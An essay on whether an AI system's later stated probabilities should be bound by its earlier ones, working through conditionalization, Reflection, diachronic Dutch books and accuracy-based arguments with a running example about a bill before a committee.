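# Should an AI system's later probabilities be bound by the ones it stated earlier?

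## What it would mean for an earlier probability to bind a later one

Large language models and other AI systems often state probabilities, such as the chance that a candidate will win, that a drug trial will succeed, or that the answer they have just given is correct. If a system is asked the same question repeatedly over several weeks, its number will probably change. Sometimes this is because there has been news or the system has corrected an earlier mistake, and sometimes only the wording of the prompt has changed. Philosophers have long asked how far a person's earlier probabilities should limit their later ones, and statisticians have their own version of the question.

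The vocabulary comes from Bayesian epistemology, the study of belief as a matter of degree. Someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a degree of belief, or credence, of 0.8 in it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. The field has two core norms. The first is that credences held at one moment should obey the laws of probability, so that credences in a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. The second, which philosophers dispute much more, is that credences should change in a particular way when evidence comes in.

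### A bill before a committee

Suppose that on Monday a system gives a 30% probability that a certain bill becomes law this year (call this claim B) and a 40% probability that a committee approves it (E). It also gives two conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of one claim on the supposition that another is true. If the committee approves, B gets 60%, written P(B|E) = 0.6. If the committee does not approve, B gets 10%. The bill can become law by either route, and the numbers fit together:

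0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

If the system had given 45% for B and kept the other three numbers, its probabilities would already have been inconsistent on Monday, before any later answer. A same-time check can find this kind of error because it tests whether probabilities given for related questions at one time fit together. A cross-time check compares the probabilities given for one question at different times.

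On Thursday the committee approves the bill, and the system, asked again about B, repeats 30%. This is inconsistent with Monday, when it gave B a 60% probability if the committee approved the bill. If the approval is all it has learned since, consistency requires it to move to 60%. A rejection would have required a move to 10%. A cross-time check that measured only movement would miss the inconsistency and give the system a perfect score, because its probability for B did not change. Someone could still defend Thursday's 30%, but only by retracting Monday's 60%.

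### Four requirements

"Be consistent over time" can mean at least four things, which differ in what they constrain and in what someone must know about the evidence to apply them.

| Requirement | Content | What it constrains | What one must know about the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Repeat the number unless evidence arrives | The later probability | Whether any arrived |
| Conditionalization | On learning exactly E, adopt the old conditional probability given E | The later probability | Everything the system learned in between |
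| Reflection | Match the present credence to the credence one expects to have later | The earlier probability | Nothing specific, only where one's credence might go and how likely each destination is |
| Martingale property in data | Show no predictable average change over many questions | The average difference between earlier and later | What the system knew at the earlier time |

Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, with no new evidence in between. Most people would call Frank irrational. Jennifer Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, turns that reaction into a norm, "diachronic evidentialism", under which a person's state of belief should change only by updating on new evidence. Carr grants that this norm is strong and mentions a weaker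 one that also permits changes due to forgetting. Titelbaum's *Continuing on* (2015) traces the problem with such drifting to reasoning itself, which takes time and fails if its starting points change midway. Hedden instead holds that the evidence fixes what Frank should believe at every hour, and that what he believed at breakfast has no independent bearing on it. Whether past opinions carry any authority depends on the accuracy arguments. Either way, a rule against changing without new evidence settles very little about the bill, because the committee's vote is new evidence and later probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5% would all comply.

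Conditionalization does settle it. The rule, as the Blackwell Companion entry *Conditionalization* has it, is that if E is everything you learn, your new credence in any claim should equal your old credence in that claim given E. The old conditional credence is itself a ratio, P(B and E) divided by P(E). One can watch the rule at work by splitting Monday's opinion into its four possibilities:

- approved and becomes law, 24%
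- approved and fails, 16%
- not approved and becomes law, 6%
- not approved and fails, 54%

Learning of the approval rules out the last two possibilities. The other two keep their ratio of 24 to 16 and scale up to total 100%, which gives 60% and 40%.

The rule applies only when E is everything the system has learned. If Thursday's report also mentions that the president has promised a veto, the system should replace P(B|E) with the probability of B given both approval and a veto threat, which it may never have stated. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, lists two further assumptions behind the betting argument for the rule: the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another and cover all the cases, and the reasoner has no chance of mistaking which one it received. Real evidence is often less clear. A rumour might raise the probability of approval from 40% to 80% without settling it.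 For such cases, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a generalization that keeps the two conditional probabilities and reweights them, which here gives B a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. But as the Blackwell entry points out, only the probability axioms then limit how far the rumour may move the probability of E, so the rule binds much less.

Reflection instead uses later credences to constrain earlier ones. Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984 as P(A | p<sub>t</sub>(A) = x) = x, meaning that on the supposition that my credence in A at a later time t will be x, my credence in A now should be x. If I am sure I will have some exact credence in A at t, my credence now must therefore equal the average of the possible later credences, each weighted by its probability. For the bill, that average is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, so Monday's answer satisfies Reflection.

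In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) describes a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, although under his own procedures every possible overnight reading would bring the morning forecast below 20%. The evening forecast is the defective one, and the defect is visible that same evening, because Reflection constrains today's credence based on today's opinion about tomorrow's credence, not on the credence one actually has tomorrow. Van Fraassen also has a looser version for people without exact credences, which requires only that the present opinion lie within the range of opinions one might come to hold. Any Monday figure from 10% to 60% would satisfy that version.

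Van Fraassen held that whoever conditionalizes automatically satisfies Reflection. Briggs reports an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg that the argument depends on confusing the opinions a reasoner might in fact reach with those it thinks it might reach. In the bill example, suppose the system will in fact move to 60% after an approval, but believes on Monday that it will get carried away and say 90%. Its expected later credence is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%, while its present credence is 30%. It therefore violates Reflection even though it always conditionalizes, which is a fairly serious problem for anyone hoping to test one requirement by testing the other.

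Reflection is related to the martingale property in statistics. A quantity is a martingale if its expected change, given what is now known, is zero. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) writes this for language models as E[Δb | b<sub>prior</sub> = p] = 0 for every p, where b<sub>prior</sub> is the earlier belief and Δb is the change in it. For example, across all the questions on which a model started at 30%, its later beliefs should also average 30%.

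The property requires the expected change in a probability to be zero, but the direction of the change can still be predictable. On Monday, the system thinks a fall is more likely than a rise, by 60% to 40%. The fall would be 20 points and the rise 30, so the expected change is zero, because 0.6 × 20 equals 0.4 × 30. Informal statements of the property tend to be slightly inaccurate on this point. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), for example, describes it as a rational agent being unable to predict the direction of its next update from what it already knows.

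A single question can hardly reveal a violation, because the property allows a jump from 30% to 60%, so a test needs many questions. But an average taken over real events mixes inconsistency with inaccuracy. Suppose the system gives Monday's four numbers for each of a hundred bills. If committees approve forty, its average later credence is 30%, the same as on Monday. If they approve only twenty, the average falls to 20%, even though the system conditionalized perfectly on every bill. The drop comes from its inaccurate 40% for approval. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by drawing the new evidence from the model's own predictions and then checking whether its current forecast equals the average of its updated ones. This isolates the inconsistency, but it requires a model that can be updated repeatedly on invented data.

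### Whose probability, and which system?

A language model's stated probability is the number it outputs when asked. There may or may not be a stable internal credence behind that number, a distinction the discussion so far has ignored. He et al. leave internal credence aside as an open research problem. Instead, they have a second model read the first model's reasoning and score the belief expressed there from 0 to 1.

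*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Dharshan Kumaran, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Models answered questions, reported their confidence, and later chose whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The reported confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran also measured the probability that the network had placed on the answer option itself. He compared the two measures on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. Across four models without extended reasoning and two question sets, the network's own probability scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and confidence stated as a number scored between 0.51 and 0.68. These judgments were about answers already given, so the result may not carry over to forecasts of bills. Still, two measures of one model's confidence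 can differ, and one could then look consistent over time while the other does not. In one pairing of model and question set, more than 98% of the stated numbers were 100, and a model that reports confidence this way would easily pass a check for stability.

We also have to decide what counts as the same system on Monday and on Thursday. *The Artificial Self* (2026), an essay on identity in AI, lists six candidates, including the trained weights, a single conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, and a lineage of successive models. Three situations matter most for probabilities over time.

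Within one conversation, the text that the model receives on Thursday includes its answers from Monday. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) explains that nothing persists inside the model between calls, so the software resends the whole conversation each time, and whatever no longer fits in the model's context window drops out. While the earlier numbers are still in the window, the model can compare its new answer with them, so it is reasonable to ask the model to honour them.

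In separate sessions without memory, the model cannot see Monday's answers. Its weights do not change during ordinary use, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains, so unless the prompt contains new information, a session on Thursday is another run of Monday's model. If the two answers differ, the cause is the wording of the prompt, chance in text generation, or a change in the surrounding software, so the comparison measures repeatability more than revision of belief. Many products fall between these two situations because they store notes or past chats outside the model and put some of them back into the prompt.

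A new model version is the hardest case. Training has changed the weights, which may mean new information, a new way of weighing old information, or both. Conditionalization would require knowing everything the new version learned and the old version's probabilities conditional on all of it, and nobody has those. The old version's probabilities also may not be the new version's past opinions in any sense that matters. Hedden raises this doubt about people with a thought experiment in which a teletransporter destroys a traveller and builds two exact duplicates. He argues that we can say what each duplicate ought to believe from its own evidence, without first deciding whether either is the original traveller. Such duplication is routine for software. According to the abstract of Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, David Chalmers holds that when we talk to a language model, we are talking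 to a virtual entity tied to a conversation-based thread of memory. If that is right, two sessions without shared memory are more like two forecasters with the same schooling than like one forecaster on two days.

### Accuracy and sure loss

This report uses two measures of accuracy, calibration and the Brier score. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the claims come true, so that about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% come true. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be nearly useless, for instance by giving every bill the historical rate at which bills pass. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 30% that a bill will become law scores 0.09 if the bill fails and 0.49 if it passes into law.

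A model can be accurate without being consistent. Reason and colleagues compared models for tables of data. On seven of eight datasets, the most accurate was one of the two variants of TabPFN, a neural network built for such tables. On all five classification datasets, TabPFN was also at least ten times as incoherent, by their measure, as a less accurate model. A model can also be consistent but inaccurate, if it updates correctly from bad assumptions.

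The classic argument that inconsistency is nevertheless a fault uses bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the bettor's own probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. A system that gave 30% to B and 80% to not-B would pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if B is true, and 80 cents for one that pays a dollar if B is false. Exactly one ticket would pay, so the system would be certain to lose ten cents. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bets are made at different times. A system is open to one if its policy is to state 60% on the supposition of approval but 30% once approval has come.

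## The betting argument for consistency over time

The philosopher David Lewis devised the diachronic Dutch book against systems that depart from conditionalization, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) gives a compact version that applies directly to the bill.

### Four cents on the bill

On Monday, the system gave the committee a 40% chance of approving the bill (E). It gave the bill a 60% chance of becoming law (B) if approved and a 10% chance otherwise. Suppose the system has a settled way of responding to news, and on learning of an approval, its probability for B will move to 50% instead of 60%. A bookmaker who knows this can take money from the system without knowing anything about politics, as long as the system buys and sells dollar tickets at its own probabilities.

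On Monday the system pays 60 cents for a ticket on B, with a full refund if the committee does not approve. It also pays 4 cents for a side bet that returns 10 cents if the committee approves, which is a fair price given the system's 40% probability of approval. On Thursday, if the committee has approved, the bookmaker offers 50 cents for the ticket. That is now the system's fair price, so it sells.

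| Trade (net result in dollars) | Approved, becomes law | Approved, fails | Not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: refundable ticket on B at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Monday: side bet at 0.04 | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Thursday: sale of the ticket at 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | no sale |
| Total | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The system buys at 60 cents and sells at 50, which leaves it ten cents down whether or not the bill passes. But this happens only if the committee approves. The side bet spreads the loss over both cases. The system pays four cents up front and receives ten cents if the committee approves, so it loses four cents either way. In general, the sure loss per dollar ticket is the gap between the two probabilities times the probability of the evidence, here 0.10 × 0.40. The same ten-point gap after an event with a probability of 1% would cost a tenth of a cent. If the system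 were going to move to 70%, the bookmaker would reverse every trade, so the bookmaker has to know on Monday whether the system will move above or below 60%.

A system that moves to 60% sells the ticket for what it paid and loses nothing. This holds in general because, as Skyrms explains, any payoff a bookmaker can get from a conditionalizer by betting over several days is also available by betting on the first day alone. Bruno de Finetti had already proved that nobody can make a Dutch book on a single day against credences that obey the laws of probability. Conditionalization is therefore the only safe updating rule in this setting.

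In the last column of the table, the committee rejects the bill and the system correctly moves to 10%, yet it still loses four cents. It loses them because it was disposed to make the faulty revision, though it never did so. This is why Skyrms applies the word "coherent" to a strategy, meaning today's prices together with a rule for changing them. He adds that the proof does not show that anyone must have such a rule. A person can perhaps leave Thursday's opinion open until Thursday, but a language model whose weights stay the same all week has something close to a rule, whether or not anyone chose it. Apart from chance variation in the output, a tester can discover that rule on Monday by putting news of an approval into the prompt and reading the answer.

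### The parallel argument for Reflection

Van Fraassen's 1984 argument uses the same trades but replaces the committee's decision with a fact about the bettor. In the earlier example, the system that distrusts itself assigns a 40% chance to getting carried away and giving B 90% on Thursday. Its current probability for B, conditional on that happening, is only 60%, but Reflection requires 90%.

Because the later probability is now the higher one, the bookmaker takes the other side. On Monday the system sells a ticket on B for 60 cents, on the condition that the sale is cancelled unless its probability for B on Thursday is 90%. It also pays 12 cents for a side bet that returns 30 cents if that probability is 90%. If it is, the system buys the ticket back for 90 cents. It loses 30 cents on the ticket and gets 30 cents from the side bet, so it is down the 12 cents it paid for the side bet. If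 the probability is anything else, the sale is cancelled and the side bet returns nothing, so the system is again down 12 cents.

But this system may conditionalize perfectly, in which case it loses 12 cents only because it made a losing bet about its own behaviour. Most philosophers also think Reflection is too demanding, since someone who expects to take a drug that causes delusions should not adopt the delusions in advance. If Reflection is false, the Dutch book argument for it must have a flaw, and the Lewis-Teller argument may share that flaw because it has the same form. Van Fraassen wrote in 1995 that he no longer wanted to rely on Dutch book arguments, although he still saw heuristic value in them.

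### How much a bookmaker can take

The classical argument shows that a sure loss exists, but not how large it can be relative to what the bettor owns. Reason and colleagues answer this using the gap between a system's present prediction and its expected later prediction. For the bill, the present prediction is 30%. Given how the system will actually respond to news, its expected later prediction is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. The total variation distance between two predictions, D, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For a yes-or-no question, D is the difference between the two numbers, which is 0.04 here.

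Their version of the book has three trades:

- On Monday, the system pays 30 cents for a ticket on B.
- Also on Monday, it sells for 26 cents a contract that obliges it to pay out, on Thursday, whatever its price for such a ticket then is. That will be 50 cents after an approval and 10 cents after a rejection, so 26 cents is fair by its own lights.
- On Thursday, it sells the ticket back at that day's price and uses the money to settle the contract.

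It has paid 30 cents and kept 26.

The system would lose more with larger stakes, but Reason and colleagues require that it can always cover the largest possible payout on the contracts it has sold. If it starts with wealth of 1 and each ticket pays s, it has 1 − Ds left after Monday's trades and may owe s after Thursday's. So s can be at most 1/(1 + D), and the sure loss can be at most D/(1 + D) of initial wealth. They prove that no other set of trades in this setting guarantees a larger loss. For the bill, the limit is 0.04/1.04, or about 3.85%. That is small for one round, but if the system kept the same gap and the bookmaker repeated the trades, eighteen rounds would take slightly more than half of its wealth.

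The bound covers contracts on the bill and contracts on the committee, but not tickets that depend on both, like the refundable one, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A system that moves to 50% after an approval and to about 17% after a rejection has an expected later prediction of 30%, so D is zero. The Lewis-Teller trades would still cost it four cents if it had stated the 60% conditional probability on Monday. D is also hard to estimate from a limited number of trial updates, so Reason and colleagues measure the incoherence ratio instead.

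### Two people who disagree

In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen objected that credences held at different times do not need to fit together. As Briggs reports the view, believing a claim on Monday and denying it on Thursday is no more a fault than two people disagreeing about it. Two people who disagree can also lose money between them, but nobody would call either of them irrational for it. For example, if Ben would sell a ticket that pays out if B is true for 50 cents and Ann would pay 60 for one, a bookmaker can buy from Ben, sell to Ann and keep ten cents.

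Briggs replies that people have to draw inferences and make plans, which requires their earlier and later selves to agree better than two strangers do. They may still change their minds, but they should avoid a policy of revision that seems senseless to them now. Skyrms's focus on strategies suggests a further reply, and I think it is hard to find a better one. Ann and Ben have no common plan, whereas on Monday the system has both a price of 60 cents and a disposition to sell at 50. Because this conflict exists before Thursday, the reply does not have to assume that past opinions carry authority.

 

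That reply works only for a policy that the system already has on Monday. If Thursday's number comes from a new model version with different training, nobody could have worked it out from Monday's system, and Christensen's comparison with two people seems right. But Ann and Ben each bear only their own losses, while a company that runs two versions of a model as traders bears the losses of both, so it has a good reason to make their prices agree, even if neither version is at fault.

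### Declining the first bet

Patrick Maher, drawing on Isaac Levi, objected in 1992 that an agent can foresee the loss. The system knows on Monday that it will sell for 50 cents after an approval, and therefore that buying leads to a certain loss of four cents. Declining seems to cost nothing, so the system declines.

Skyrms answers that the original theorem contains no option to decline, because the system in it posts its prices and honours them. He then allows the system to decline and finds that this does not help, because the bookmaker can wait. If the committee approves, the bookmaker returns on Thursday and offers 50 cents for a ticket on B, and the system accepts because it now considers that price fair. By Monday's probabilities, the ticket is worth 60 cents after an approval, so the sale has an expected cost of ten cents. Approval has a probability of 40%, so declining has an expected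 cost of four cents, the same as betting. If the bookmaker adds a tiny premium to every trade, the system will prefer the sure loss to declining, because it collects the premium more often that way.

Skyrms also checks that the bookmaker would have a reason to return. A bookmaker who shares Monday's probabilities and conditionalizes will value the ticket at 60 cents on Thursday, and so will be willing to pay 50 cents for it.

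However, the two costs are equal only in expectation. A system that declines on Monday and sells on Thursday ends up 50 cents ahead if the approved bill then fails, so its loss is no longer sure. The sale is also fair by Thursday's 50% and bad only by Monday's 60%. Skyrms has shown that a plan to move to 50% is bad when judged on Monday, but this gives a system that has already reached 50% on Thursday no reason to go back to 60%.

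Skyrms agrees with Maher that being rational does not require being coherent no matter what. His example is Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to change his mind about whether it is safe to sail towards them. Ulysses could make that change fit conditionalization by deciding beforehand that sailing is certainly safe if he hears the song. But the betting argument gives him no reason to do this, and it would not remove the problem, since the new conditional probability would itself be an unexplained departure from the old one.

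### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt in order to keep the betting argument for conditionalization and drop the one for Reflection. Someone who believes both a claim and its denial is incoherent, because no possible situation makes both true. But someone who believes that he holds contradictory beliefs is only doubting himself, since he could hold such beliefs and may have good evidence that he does.

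Briggs turns this into a "suppositional test" for Dutch books. The test holds fixed the bets an agent actually accepts and calculates what they would pay in other possible situations, including those in which the agent would have had different credences and refused the bets. The bets reveal incoherence only if they lose money in every situation.

Suppose the self-distrusting system will in fact give 60% on Thursday. It then makes only Monday's two trades and loses 12 cents. If its Thursday probability were instead 90% and the trades stayed the same, it would earn 18 cents on the side bet. If the bill then failed, it would also keep the 60 cents from the ticket it sold, for a total gain of 78 cents. Because the system does not lose in every situation, Briggs classes it as self-doubting.

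One could apply the same argument to the system that violates conditionalization. If the committee rejects the bill, that system has made only Monday's trades, which would have earned it 46 cents in an imagined situation where the committee approves the bill and it becomes law. Briggs rules out this argument using Lewis's assumption that the agent cannot be mistaken about its evidence. Once the system has learned of the rejection, the only relevant situations are those where the committee rejects the bill, and the system loses four cents in all of them.

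Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, applies that assumption to Reflection as well. If the self-distrusting system will know on Thursday what its own probability is, that knowledge is part of its evidence, so Briggs's rule no longer lets us consider situations in which the probability is different. This removes the 78-cent gain, and the system now counts as incoherent under the test. But knowing one's own credence cannot turn reasonable self-doubt into incoherence. A diner who suspects that she will forget tonight's meal does not become incoherent because a bet tomorrow will reveal how confident she is then.

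In correspondence with Mahtani, Briggs accepted this result and defended it. Briggs held that an agent who, for all she knows, might fail to conditionalize is not a true conditionalizer, even if she happens to arrive at the right credence. Mahtani replies with the example of a chess spectator who hears from a very reliable master that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator runs through the moves quickly, picks the right player, and is confident but not certain. It would be unreasonable to call her incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the two betting arguments either both succeed or both fail.

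A language model can easily meet Mahtani's extra condition for stated probabilities, because its answer becomes part of the text it then reads. The test therefore gives the wrong result in a case that is ordinary for such systems.

### A bookmaker who can be mistaken

Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, agrees with Mahtani about the test but finds a different asymmetry between the arguments. Van Fraassen's bookmaker has to know on Thursday whether the system's credence is exactly 90%. If it is 90% and the bookmaker believes otherwise, the final trade never happens, and the system can keep its winnings from Monday. People do misjudge one another's credences, and Rescorla argues that they misjudge their own too. A defence lawyer may persuade himself that he believes his client is innocent while remaining fairly sure that the client is guilty.

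Lewis's bookmaker also relies on nobody being mistaken about the committee's decision. Suppose that on Thursday the system and the bookmaker both hear a false report of an approval, and the bookmaker buys a ticket on B from the system for 50 cents. When they learn that the report was false, the bookmaker refunds Monday's ticket, and the system has lost four cents on the side bet. But if the bill fails, the system keeps the 50 cents and is 46 cents ahead.

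Rescorla fixes this by making Thursday's trade refundable too if the committee did not in fact approve. The system then loses four cents in every case, whether the report was true or false.

No similar repair is possible for Reflection. Rescorla proves that a conditionalizer whose credences obey the laws of probability cannot suffer a sure loss in this wider setting, whatever it thinks about its own future credences. For example, the self-distrusting system gives B 60% on the supposition that its credence in B on Thursday is 90%. If all evidence must be true, as in van Fraassen's set-up, the system cannot conditionalize on the discovery that its credence is 90%, because doing so would put its credence at 60% and make the discovery false. It is therefore forced to violate conditionalization. If evidence can be false, the system can become certain that its credence is 90% when it is really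 60%, and it will then refuse to buy the ticket back for 90 cents. Rescorla admits that this is a strange way to learn something, but a loss is guaranteed only if it happens in every possible case, including strange ones.

Mahtani's example of an agent who will know her own credence seems to bring back the sure loss. Rescorla replies that a loss is sure in the relevant sense only if the agent has no way of winning from her own point of view. Someone who doubts that Hesperus is Phosphorus (both are names for Venus) may bet against it. He is bound to lose, but that does not make him irrational. Similarly, an agent who will in fact know her credence on Thursday may still think on Monday that she could be mistaken about it. Rescorla grants for the sake of argument that the Dutch book might work against agents who rule out every such mistake, but he doubts that any exist.

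In a separate paper from 2015, Mahtani rejected van Fraassen's argument, arguing that a genuine Dutch book should lose money however one reinterprets the non-logical words in the bets. Rescorla agrees that van Fraassen's argument fails but rejects Mahtani's reason, because he thinks people bet on what a sentence means, so changing the meaning changes the bet. He also considers his result compatible with Richard Pettigrew's betting argument for a more general reflection principle, which does not concern credences about one's own credences.

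Van Fraassen's *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), a comment on Rescorla's paper, defends principles that Rescorla rejects. Van Fraassen grants that Rescorla's results have value "in the borderland between theories of cognition and formal epistemology". He approaches both same-time coherence and updating policies through the practical requirements they must meet.

Rescorla's response is less convincing for stated probabilities than for credences. If a system trades at the number it prints, the bookmaker can read that number as easily as the system can. A system that expects to print 90% and trade at that price really would lose the 12 cents. Its opinion on Monday may still be entirely reasonable, because a system that is likely to exaggerate is right to expect that it will. The remedy is to stop exaggerating or to stop trading on exaggerated numbers. Raising Monday's probability to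 match the exaggerated one would only add an error.

### Systems that trade and systems that only report

If a system trades on both days at its stated probabilities, and others can work out how it responds to news, it has a practical reason to conditionalize. Losses can also occur without a bookmaker. Suppose a company will prepare for the new law only if the system gives it a probability above 55%. On Monday the company pays consultants $1,000 to stay available in case the committee approves, because it would hire them at 60%. The committee approves, the system gives 50%, and the company sends the consultants away. It would not have hired them after a rejection either, so the $1,000 is wasted in both cases. The company could have discovered this on Monday by asking the system what probability it would give after an approval.

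Reason and colleagues find that incoherence matters when someone acts before an update and values the action by the predictions that will follow it. Their main example is choosing which data to collect next. Several standard formulas for the value of new data are equivalent if a model is coherent, but they can rank the options differently if it is not. When the formulas led to different choices, how much worse the results were depended mainly on the accuracy of the model's predictions. Reason and colleagues therefore treat incoherence as a sign of a possible problem, not proof of one.

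A system that only reports probabilities has no money to lose, so the betting argument just shows that its Monday probabilities and its way of updating set two different prices for the same bet. Even showing this requires the system to have stated on Monday its probability for the bill given the approval. If a forecaster publishes only 30% for the bill on Monday and 50% after the approval, nobody can construct the Lewis-Teller trades.

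The trades also don't show which number to correct. The system could remove the sure loss either by planning to move to 60% after an approval or by lowering Monday's conditional probability to 50%, which would bring its probability for the bill down to 26%. If approved bills of this kind become law half the time, the second correction is better, because the planned move to 50% was already sound.

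Much depends on whether stating a probability means taking on a commitment or describing the speaker's state of mind. Green and Hitchcock (1994) contrast these views in *Reflections on reflection* and argue that Reflection makes better sense on the descriptive one. An operator can turn a system's probability into a commitment by offering to trade at it, and Monday's price then binds like any other contract. Without such an offer, the probability is an estimate, and what matters is its accuracy.

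## The accuracy argument and the authority of past opinions

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, defended conditionalization by appeal to accuracy rather than bets. They proved that, under certain conditions, it is the only updating rule that maximizes expected accuracy, calculated from the credences a reasoner has before the evidence comes in.

### The best plan by Monday's probabilities

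In their set-up, the system chooses a plan on Monday for which credences to adopt on Thursday, given each thing it might learn by then. Those credences can depend only on what the system will have learned. "Say 100% if the bill becomes law and 0% if it fails" would score perfectly, but the system couldn't carry it out on Thursday, when only the committee's decision is known.

Each plan has an expected Brier score. If the probability of a claim is p and the system states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the uncertainty that remains however well the system answers, and the second is the penalty for stating anything other than p. A system that follows its conditional probabilities pays no penalty. It expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 after an approval and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 after a rejection, so overall it expects

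0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15

A system that plans to repeat 30% whatever the committee does has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is worse. Even a system that overreacts, moving to 90% after an approval and 0% after a rejection, has a better expected score of 0.192.

The system in the betting argument, which moves to 50% after an approval instead of 60%, has an expected inaccuracy of 0.154. The extra 0.004 is the probability of approval times the square of the ten-point gap. The sure loss from bets grew in proportion to the gap, but the loss of accuracy grows with its square, so a one-point gap would add only 0.00004. Anyone who cares mainly about accuracy therefore has good reason to correct large departures from conditionalization but very little reason to correct small ones.

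The proof works only for measures of accuracy that are "strictly proper", meaning that a system with coherent probabilities expects them to score better than any alternative. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome is not, because it would reward exaggeration. A system with a credence of 60% would expect a distance of 0.48 if it said 60% and only 0.40 if it said 100%.

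Like the betting argument, the proof assumes that the system will learn exactly one item from a known list of possibilities. It also assumes that one should choose the plan with the best expected score. Some decision theorists deny this because they think a person may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow showed in 2022 that Lara Buchak's well-known theory of this kind recommends planning to update by a different rule.

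### Doing better in every case

Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, ask why we should use Monday's credences to evaluate the plans. If the reason is that the evidence supports only those credences, then the result applies only to people who already have the uniquely correct credences. And choosing a plan with a poor expected score is not inconsistent, any more than buying a lottery ticket is.

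In their own argument, they score Monday's credences and the plan as a pair, by adding the inaccuracy on the two days. They prove that if the plan does not conditionalize, some other pair whose plan does conditionalize is more accurate in every possible case.

Three forecasts about the bill illustrate this. On Monday the system gives 40% to approval and 24% to the bill being approved and becoming law, which implies 60% for the bill after an approval. But it plans to say 50% on Thursday if the approval happens. Suppose it replaced the 40%, 24% and 50% with 41.2%, 21.6% and 52.4%, which fit together because 0.216 divided by 0.412 is about 0.524. The table adds up the squared errors for each set, leaving out Thursday's forecast after a rejection, which is the same in both rows.

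| Forecasts | Approved, becomes law | Approved, fails | Not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 24%, then 50% | 1.1876 | 0.6676 | 0.2176 |
| 41.2% and 21.6%, then 52.4% | 1.1870 | 0.6670 | 0.2164 |

The improvement is tiny but certain, and recognizing it doesn't require trusting Monday's credences. The better pair changes both Monday's and Thursday's numbers, so the argument shows that the combination is flawed but not which day's credences are at fault.

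This proof needs stronger assumptions about how to measure accuracy. The measure must be strictly proper and continuous, and it must add up across claims and across days, although Pettigrew and Briggs allow one day to count for more than the other. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a mistake in part of the theorem. Pettigrew and Briggs had claimed that no alternative could match a conditionalizing pair in every case and beat it in some, but this fails if the system gave the evidence a probability of zero. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, so any response counts as conditionalizing, even becoming certain on Thursday that the committee rejected a bill it has just approved. Nielsen repairs the argument by requiring the system to become certain of whatever it learns. The problem could come up in practice if a model rounds a small probability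 down to 0%, because its stated probabilities then don't determine what it should think if the event happens.

Nielsen also says that his assumption of a neat list of possible evidence, which he keeps for the sake of the proof, is not really defensible. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, assumes less. His "Weak General Reflection Principle" requires one's present credences to be a weighted average of the sets of credences one might have later, using the same weights for every claim. Van Fraassen's range version of Reflection is looser because it applies to each claim separately. Suppose that on Monday the system gave 40% to approval and 45% to the bill. After an approval, these would become 100% and 60%, and after a rejection, 0% and 10%. Each Monday number lies within its range, but no single pair of weights produces both. The 40% for approval requires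 weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which would give the bill 30% rather than 45%.

Pettigrew proves that credences violate this principle exactly when some alternative set of present and later credences would be more accurate in every case. He makes the same assumptions about accuracy as before and considers only a finite number of possible later credences. The principle covers evidence that makes nothing certain, such as the rumour about the committee. If the evidence makes the system certain of exactly one of several rival claims, conditionalization follows, even if that claim is false.

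### From a good plan to a required answer

These results show which plan looks best on Monday, or which combinations of credences are faulty, but not that the system has to say 60% on Thursday after an approval. Pettigrew and Briggs give the example of someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind, and sells them to a friend in the afternoon for slightly less. Never buying the tickets would certainly have been better, but changing one's mind is not irrational. Pettigrew and Briggs therefore hold that the earlier and later credences ought to match, but not that someone with the earlier credences must adopt the later ones that match. They also admit that they do not know how to answer a sceptic who cares only about accuracy at a single time.

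One could close the gap with what the philosopher Sarah Paul calls diachronic continence, a principle against dropping a plan unless something happens that the plan did not allow for. This would commit the system to 60%. But someone who doubts the authority of past opinions will probably also doubt the authority of past plans, and a language model may never have made a plan.

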